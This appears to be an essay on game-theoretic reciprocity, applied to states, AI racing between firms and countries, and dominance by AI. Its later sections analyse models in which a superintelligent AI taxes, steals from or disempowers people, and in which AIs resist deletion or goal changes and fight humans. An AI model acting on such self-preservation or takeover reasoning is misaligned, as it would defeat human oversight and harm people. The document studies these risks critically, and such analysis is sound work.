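Such a ruler also has some reason to provide public goods. If he takes half of all output, he gains from any road or irrigation canal that adds more than twice its cost to production. He will neglect a road that adds only one and a half times its cost, although his subjects would benefit from it.

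The ruler could instead seize all 50 units this year, after which nobody would produce anything worth taking. Taking 25 units every year is at least as good for the ruler if 25/(1 − δ) ≥ 50, or δ ≥ 0.5. In the terms of the repeated game, T is 50, R is 25 and P is 0. A ruler who expects to lose power soon has a low δ and behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought subjects therefore had a reason to want their king to have an heir.

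When farmers plant less after a ruler confiscates their crop, the calculation is the same as in grim trigger, but this is reciprocity only in a loose sense. They plant less because planting is no longer worthwhile, not to punish the ruler, and they would do the same if a flood had taken the crop and they expected another. They would be reciprocating if they withheld output to change the ruler's conduct, as strikers do.

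A stronger party's dependence on a weaker one limits exploitation, but the weaker party can still lose a great deal. In the example, the people lose three-quarters of what they could have produced and kept, and the ruler has no reason to offer better terms. Even this limit holds only if he can't force them to work. Plantation owners in the Americas depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people and got it by violence. The limit also disappears if the ruler finds another source of income, as has happened in several states where oil revenue leaves the government needing little from its citizens.

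### Binding oneself through institutions

A strong state may also choose to limit its own power. In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2001) asks why the winners of major wars sometimes do this, and compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Weaker states fear that a victor will dominate or abandon them. If it joins institutions that give them a say and make its conduct more predictable, they have less reason to resist it or ally against it. The victor gives up some short-term gains, but it avoids having to coerce everyone and gets rules in its favour that may outlast its lead.

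The last of these benefits is reciprocity with a long delay. Suppose a dominant state could exploit the others for 5 points a round for the next k rounds. After that they would be strong enough to retaliate, and it would earn 1 point a round. If it accepts shared rules now, it gets 3 points a round throughout. The rules are at least as good if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is the same condition as when a cheat goes undetected for k rounds. With the standard payoffs, a state that expects its dominance to last ten rounds needs a δ of at least 0.93 to accept the rules. If it expects to stay dominant for twenty, it needs 0.97. A state that never expects to decline has no reason of this kind to bind itself, however patient it is.

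The calculation depends on the others continuing to honour the rules once they are stronger. Their promise to do so is subject to the commitment problem that arises whenever power shifts. Ikenberry answers that institutions are hard to dismantle once governments and firms have adapted to them. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly, because foreigners can watch their decisions being made and lobby to change them.

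The recent American record is a hard test of this argument. The United States built much of the trading system and for decades usually followed its rules, even when it lost disputes. In December 2003, President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against them and when the European Union was about to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports. His decision is therefore at least as much evidence of ordinary reciprocity between equals as of self-binding.

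The United States later disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking all new appointments from 2017, and the body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, so the policy was not limited to one president. The tariffs of 2025 went much further, and in January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and announced that it would leave 66 other international bodies and agreements.

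The record doesn't quite refute Ikenberry. Seventy years of mostly keeping the rules is a long time, and his theory doesn't require institutions to hold forever. But the institutions held least well where a determined government could leave or obstruct them while losing little. Leaving also meant a smaller loss for the United States than for its partners because, as Urpelainen argues, the larger economy usually depends less on an agreement. If the strong side loses little by canceling a commitment, the weak side is roughly where it would be without one.

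Domestic institutions restrained the government more effectively in one respect. After American companies and state governments sued, the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs. The administration had to stop collecting them, although it soon imposed others. The ruling did not depend on any foreign threat, and it benefited foreign exporters, including those from countries too small to retaliate.

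## Mutual restraint between AI rivals of similar strength

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably favour a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. Each developer gains by having better models than its rivals, but very capable AI might cause a disaster that would hurt all of them, including those behind.

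AI development is what economists call a dynamic game, in which each move changes the choices that follow. A company that builds a stronger model, for example, still has it in the next round. The ordinary repeated game fits tariffs better, because a government can raise a tariff this year and lower it next year, which leaves both sides roughly where they started.

### A model of racing and pacing

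Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which measures how likely a disaster is at each moment, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold.

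Until then, firm i's profit is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and the firms discount the future by about 30 percent a year. If both race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year until disaster strikes. If both pace (advance along the safety threshold at speed g), their profits grow by about 5 percent a year and disaster never strikes.

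The hazard may rise as racing firms leave the threshold behind, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number. The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is actually worth. Per unit of current profit, the two paths are worth

both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ_eff)

both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together if λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. These two thresholds divide the possible values of λ_eff into three regions.

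| Effective hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms would rather race together than pace together, a situation Oye calls Deadlock. The danger to everyone else could still be enormous, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to others.

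Reciprocity matters most between the cutoffs. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, firms between the cutoffs face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They can then sustain pacing through grim trigger, in which each firm paces until its rival races, then races permanently. Above the upper cutoff, a firm does best to pace if its rival does, even without any threat of retaliation.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance, since patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

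However, restraint can come too late. Models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. If safety is far enough behind, the firms would rather keep racing than wait for it to catch up, even under the strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of how a firm can be trapped in a race. They choose a hazard that rises steadily with distance and gives an effective hazard of 0.9. The leading firm starts on the safety threshold, and its rival is 0.1 units behind, which is one year of work at full speed. If both race, there is an even chance of disaster within about six and a half years.

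Suppose the leader slows to the speed of safety but the rival always races. The rival catches up in two years. During that time the leader's profit stays level, because the gains from its own slower progress only offset the harm from the rival's. Measured in decades of profit at the starting rate, those two years are worth 0.1504 to the leader. It then resumes racing, which is worth 0.3448 from that point on, or 0.1892 discounted back to the start. Slowing is worth 0.3396 in total, so the leader chooses to race from the start, which is worth 0.3448.

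If the rival also slowed down once it had caught up, the future from then on would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the leader's slowdown would be worth about 0.370 in total. The leader risks a small loss by slowing down, but could gain more than that. With these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But an actual company would find it hard to estimate this chance or the hazard.

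### Models that rivals cannot see

A company can use a new model internally before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a lag, L, before a capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

When the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing cannot be an equilibrium at any lag L. Above the second cutoff, it can be an equilibrium at every lag. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only when L is at or below some limit L*. Slow detection has a similar effect on treaties, but here the cheat also keeps its lead after the other side finds out.

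We can calculate the limit for the same growth and discount rates by assuming a constant hazard above the threshold. If the hazard is 0.9 and the rival keeps pacing for L decades, secret racing is worth (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 during that time and e^(−2.4L)/2.9 afterwards. The total equals 0.4, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61, or 6.1 years.

| Approximate hazard per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
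|---|---|
| **5 percent** | 0 |
| **6 percent** | 0.9 years |
| **7 percent** | 2.0 years |
| **8 percent** | 3.5 years |
| **9 percent** | 6.1 years |
| **10 percent** | No limit |

The exact lags mean little because they depend on invented growth rates. But when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a delay of several months could be too long.

AI models seem able to cause harm before they are deployed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to an internal OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such incidents make secret racing riskier for the company that does it and expose its rivals to dangers they may not know about.

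Outsiders have few ways to measure how far internal models are ahead of released ones. In May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in companies could report progress before deployment, so outsiders would learn of it sooner without a company having to release its model.

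Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a reason for caution about partial transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm learns immediately when its rival stops, the race always ends by the point where further progress is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that has stopped. If firms learn this slowly enough, both may race until disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race to ruin. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. Faster detection can eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection restores it. An evaluator who reports once a year might therefore do less good than one who reports every week, and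 might even do some harm.

### Verifying an agreement between states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. An evaluator that American companies invite in would help only if Beijing trusted its reports, and an evaluator that Chinese companies invite in would likewise need Washington's trust.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the two countries, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research while keeping current safe applications available. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. The limit on training is probably easier to check, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Research ideas, like oil discharges at sea, are harder to observe.

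In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about verification. They argue that a state could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), because its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would reveal it. They also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems plausible for a separate government programme, but less so where companies train new models and serve customers in the same data centres.

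### Whether it is rational to race

Some people think restraint would be a mistake even if others could verify it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, criticize the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. As they describe it, the case assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it first would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

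Supporters of racing fear above all that an authoritarian state will win. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei described China in January 2026 as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". By September he was calling for slower development, so people who share this fear do not always favour a race.

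Supporters can also argue that slowing down does little for safety. Researchers need powerful models to study, and the models may eventually help with the research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that safety research is much less useful if nobody in the race can stop. A test showing that a model is dangerous achieves little if the model's developer feels forced to continue. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Technical research also does not remove other dangers, such as the deliberate misuse of AGI and attacks by states that fear losing the race.

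Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view of those who support racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, where defecting means racing. They lower P, the payoff when both states race, from 2 to 1 because a race is so dangerous. Each state would still do better by racing in a single round, whatever the other did, but the minimum δ at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The argument therefore strengthens the case for an agreement, but it doesn't by itself give a state reason to hold back alone. They also think that a state can influence whether its rival races, which a single-round table leaves out.

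Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes the race self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the rival could steal the technology instead, the leader would lose its lead. Losing control of a system that could defeat any military would be a catastrophe, and an advantage this large would probably require progress so fast that the system became harder to control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country, including a democracy that had entered the race to protect itself.

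They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. They give a state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. This is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that the other will too. But if holding back alone were worth −100 instead of 0, it would need to be about 93 percent sure. States that fear for their survival may well see the stakes this way, so a race can be hard to avoid even in a trust dilemma.

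Much of the disagreement concerns how a state's restraint affects its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, it will race. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse that choice.

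Racing is also less attractive if the winner's advantage is unlikely to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead, which spies could erase by stealing the leading model. They report that people generally rate AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five withstands the best-resourced state attackers. If the race had no decisive winner, the loser could still retaliate, as reciprocity requires.

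### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a harsher form of deterrence. Fudenberg and Koh describe this proposal, and a 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, as ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. The retaliation would come before the rival won the AI race, while the other state could still act.

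Suppose the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and that successful sabotage gives a state that races alone 1 point instead of 4. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing alone is worth 4 − 3s points on average, which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint when s is above one third. Deterrence could then work even in a single round, if the threat were believable.

Carrying out such a threat could start a war between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman had already treated attacks of this kind as a major danger of racing, partly because an attacker might wrongly expect the conflict to stay limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among their catastrophic risks, though they think carefully designed deterrence might help. They point out that companies and governments cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from sabotaging or striking data centres.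 This makes the threat more effective but also makes a mistaken attack easier.

A state that relies on sabotage still needs monitoring. It has to notice a dangerous project in time, distinguish it from ordinary commercial development and make clear in advance what would provoke an attack. A false alarm could lead to missile strikes, whereas tit-for-tat players who misread a move may lose a few points. Like a declining state, a state that expected its rival to protect its data centres better next year would also have a reason to attack now.

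### Talks and pacing proposals in 2026

The United States and China have begun to build some of the channels that mutual restraint would need. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could see this as a reason to reveal less, just as the Soviet Union resisted inspections that might help American spies.

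On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Later that week, Trump and Xi approved a communication channel and a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other.

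Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on what counts as dangerous. But an incident alert might come only after a hidden model had caused harm.

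When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. He also says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

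Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military pledge would work. The pledge would be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. It may also be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because we don't know whether either country planned to let AI make such decisions.

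The AI laboratories have discussed slowing AI development. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, and 1,386 had signed it by September. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Amodei publicly argued for pacing in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him.

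These statements may make each company more confident that the others would join in, which matters when each would slow down if the others did, but race if the others raced. They do not show whether the companies agree on how much to slow down, when to start or who would check compliance. Critics warn that government intervention could protect the leading firms from competition. In a pacing agreement, the leaders could therefore be cooperating at the expense of smaller rivals and customers.

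The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace their work. Such a law would solve the enforcement problem among American companies, because they have a government above them. It would not bind Chinese companies, so the US government would still have to decide whether to slow down before China did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

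## When AI makes one actor dominant

Rivals of similar strength can hurt each other, but reciprocity may fail if one side's AI becomes so much better that nobody else's retaliation matters. The dominant actor could be a state or company that commands the AI, or an AI system that pursues its own ends. A dominant state would still need to feed its citizens and import goods. An AI system might eventually need nothing that people produce, though at first it would run on chips and electricity that people own. In both cases, reciprocity would depend on whether others could hurt the dominant actor, withhold something it needs or combine against it, and on whether its lead would last.

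### A state or company with far stronger AI

Several American companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think the United States might get such AI well before other countries, partly because a small lead may grow as AI helps develop better AI. Some people expect this to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, enough to prevail over all other countries combined.

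Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. That is hard to do against a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival can launch 100 warheads and the leader's defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the defences would need a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. Countries without nuclear weapons cannot threaten comparable retaliation.

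The leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, starts from the idea that AI and robots could let a country turn its output into more workers. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and stops trading with everyone else, who trade among themselves. If each side's growth rate is proportional to its output, starting at 6 percent a year for the leader and 4 percent for the others, their outputs grow as follows.

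| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| **10** | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| **15** | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| **16** | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The same calculation works against a leader that starts with less than half. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it if they all had the same AI and traded with one another. But Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

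Other countries could withhold things the leader needs. No country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, and if it doubled every month, in about seven weeks. A leader might accept such a temporary loss. But these recovery times assume that growth continues without the missing machines, and it might not if the leader couldn't make any new chips.

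The biggest obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is that other countries can copy its technology. They can buy a robot and take it apart, train their own models on a leading model's answers, or spy. They also own most of the world's factories and employ most of its workers. Forethought expects American AI to instruct German workers in German factories, so that many of the new machines end up in Germany. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

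A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would decline once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. That seems right about research secrets, but customers could still study the products they buy.

American policy currently helps other countries catch up in AI in some ways and holds them back in others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the Trump administration's goal as American dominance in AI, which the administration hopes to achieve partly through technology exports. Exports can make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also help those countries catch up. The existing controls on AI chip exports make catching up harder.

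A coalition that tries to lead faces the same large-group problems as a coalition against the leader. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the first coalition. Forethought doesn't think this risk would restrain allies who share an ideology or a single country, whose government can stop part of it from breaking away.

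A company has a government above it that can tax it, inspect it or take it over. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it surprisingly plausible. Companies can already keep important capabilities to themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too good at hacking to release publicly. A government that relied on one company's AI for its defence might hesitate to punish that company. Foreign governments may also treat a company and its government as one actor. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers saw the AI company DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

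### An AI that takes what it wants

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers an AI that is much more capable than people and doesn't care about their welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson removes people's defences one at a time to see when the AI would take everything.

He begins with people who can punish theft through their government, for example by limiting the AI's electricity. If the AI expects punishment, it buys the zinc. But people punish only when punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft costs them $10 billion, they will punish it for $3 billion but not for $15 billion, so the AI steals when punishment costs $15 billion.

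Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. People can move their production to a rival that takes less. If the local AI takes everything, they leave forever, so a patient AI takes only part of what they make, which Thompson calls skimming. This resembles grim trigger, with departure as the punishment.

If people have no rival to flee to, a patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything, for the same reason Olson's stationary bandit does. Thompson uses different letters for these payoffs than the standard ones.

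| Thompson's letter | What the AI does | Example, per year | Corresponding standard letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | Takes everything for the first time | 100 | T |
| **T** | Skims or taxes | 50 | R |
| **s** | Takes what it can after people have left or cut production | 20 | P |
| **E** | Pays for what it gets | 10 | None |

In Thompson's letters, taxing is at least as good as stealing if T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

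δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

This is the same formula as the grim-trigger threshold, with different variable names. In the example, the threshold is 50/80, or about 0.63. Taxing is worth more than stealing at a δ of 0.9 (500 against 280) but less at a δ of 0.5 (100 against 120).

Finally, Thompson gives the AI only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay for zinc before people make it. It does this if β ≥ I/E, where β is the weight it gives to the later delivery, E is what trade is worth to it, and I is what it gets by ignoring people. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, β must be at least 0.8. People deliver because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have.

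Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also impatient. He thinks impatience is unlikely, because an AI that can back itself up has no natural lifespan.

### What the model leaves out

The outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe can still be very bad. In both repeated games, the AI never pays for anything, because taxing brings in 50 a year and trading only 10, and people keep producing either way. Thompson accepts that the taxed population might be slaves. A patient owner would provide food, education and health care when these raised output, but would have no reason to provide more.

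Trade on credit looks better for people than Thompson suggests. He describes it as worse for them than taxation, but in his own payoffs they get the full benefit of trade because they can refuse to produce, which they can't do in the version with taxation. If the AI could force them to work, it would not need to pay in advance. In the model, the AI also can't take back its payment after it receives the zinc, even though it is strong enough to seize people's goods when they fail to deliver.

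An AI that could live forever may still have a low δ. If it expects its developer to replace it next year, or a rival AI to conquer its territory, it has less reason to protect future output.

The most important assumption is that people remain useful. In the example, the AI's income falls to 20 after it takes everything because people stop producing much. If it could use their land, electricity and factories to run robots instead, its later income, s, would be higher.

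| Yearly income after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes instead |
|---|---|
| **20** | 0.63 |
| **40** | 0.83 |
| **49** | 0.98 |
| **50 or more** | None |

Once s reaches 50, the AI takes everything no matter how patient it is. If s is above 50, patience makes this choice more attractive, because the AI also gains in every later year. Thompson's three conditions are therefore not all necessary. A patient AI could produce the worst outcome if it no longer needed people's work and they could neither punish it nor leave.

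Thompson suggests that people could bargain with an AI that has no interest in their resources, offering it something in exchange for doing less harm. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But this would work only if they had something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

### Turning a single conflict into repeated trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, study AIs with abilities roughly comparable to people's, which they call moderately powerful. At this stage, either side could lose a fight. Under present law, an AI is property, so its owner can delete it or change its goals. An AI whose goals differ from people's therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to stop it before it can resist.

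Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and an AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A side gets 5,000 if only it attacks, 3,000 if neither attacks, 1,000 if both attack, and 0 if only the other attacks. The winner permanently disempowers the loser, so the loser cannot retaliate in a later round. Fines would not deter the AI much, because it already expects people to shut it down.

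Giving the AI a right not to be deleted might not help, because it would reduce what people gain. Suppose people gain 5,000 by exploiting an AI that doesn't resist. They could give the AI 1,500, which it would prefer to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploitation brings in only 3,999, they can't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep at least 3,000. People might also withdraw the right later.

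Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. An agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the winner could destroy the courts too. But courts could enforce small agreements, such as one to trade computing time for a vaccine. Each trade makes both sides better off and gives each a reason to keep the other around for future trades.

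In their example, a trade is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001 points, slightly more than the 5,000 from attacking. They ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. That is wrong if the discounting is strong enough, because no number of trades would then match the gain from attacking. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000.

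This threshold is easier to meet if trades are frequent. It corresponds to a δ from one year to the next of about 0.80 with one trade a day, and about 0.97 with one a week. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so even fairly impatient parties could value trade enough to meet the threshold.

Trade can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but each side still has to expect the other to trade instead of attacking. The table shows how confident each side must be of this, assuming that neither discounts the future and that any attack comes at the start.

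| Number of trades | Total value to each side | Chance of peaceful trade needed |
|---|---|---|
| **1,667** | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| **2,000** | 6,000 | 50% |
| **3,000** | 9,000 | 20% |

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. This is reasonable evidence that trade can restrain people who remain useful to each other, but we can infer little from it about an AI that expects to stop needing its partners.

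### AIs that no longer need people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer, but they think that could take a long time to happen. Because of what economists call comparative advantage, even an AI that did everything better than people might gain by hiring them for some tasks. Similarly, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time.

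The AI could copy itself to save time, so its scarce resource would probably be chips or energy. If chips are scarce, it could hire people to maintain its data centres and save its computing power for harder problems. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy, so if energy is scarce they compete with the AI for it. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

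Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no trade, but not that trade is better than seizing what the other side has. Suppose feeding and housing a worker takes resources that an AI could use to earn $50 a day, while the worker's labour is worth $20 a day to the AI. The worker still has a comparative advantage at some task, but the AI would not willingly pay a wage that covers the worker's needs. If the AI were strong enough to take the resources, it would gain a net $30 a day.

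*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* discusses the suggestion that governments would stop AI from using too much energy. If people need that protection, they are relying on political power as well as on the value of their work. A government might well restrain the owners of ordinary AI systems, but it could not restrain an AI that no longer had to obey it.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to have nothing to gain from people and to be able to win a conflict with almost no losses. If such an AI is the first one people have to deal with, they think people would probably die whether or not it had legal rights. Rights are therefore meant to help earlier, while both sides have something to lose.

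One objection is that rights could help an AI become that powerful. In a forum discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. This answer is incomplete because people could keep earning wages while AIs bought most of the world's land and factories.

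Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties to limit this danger. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Because AIs would own property, courts could punish violations by taking it away. Salib and Goldstein also argue that giving AIs rights does not make conflict more likely, because conflict is practically certain without them. If that assumption is wrong, and people could have kept control of an AI without giving it rights, letting it accumulate wealth might create a danger that they would otherwise have avoided.

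### Promises made before anyone leads

An actor that expects to become dominant has a reason to reassure the others while they can still attack it. Patell and Guest want the United States to consider committing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that this would benefit the United States by lowering the risk of a preventive war against it.

Potential leaders may also want insurance against losing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Suppose each government values resources by their square root, so that 100 units are worth 10 and 20 units about 4.5. A deal that leaves the winner with 80 units and the loser with 20 is then worth about 6.7 on average to a state with an even chance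 of winning, compared with 5 if the winner takes all 100.

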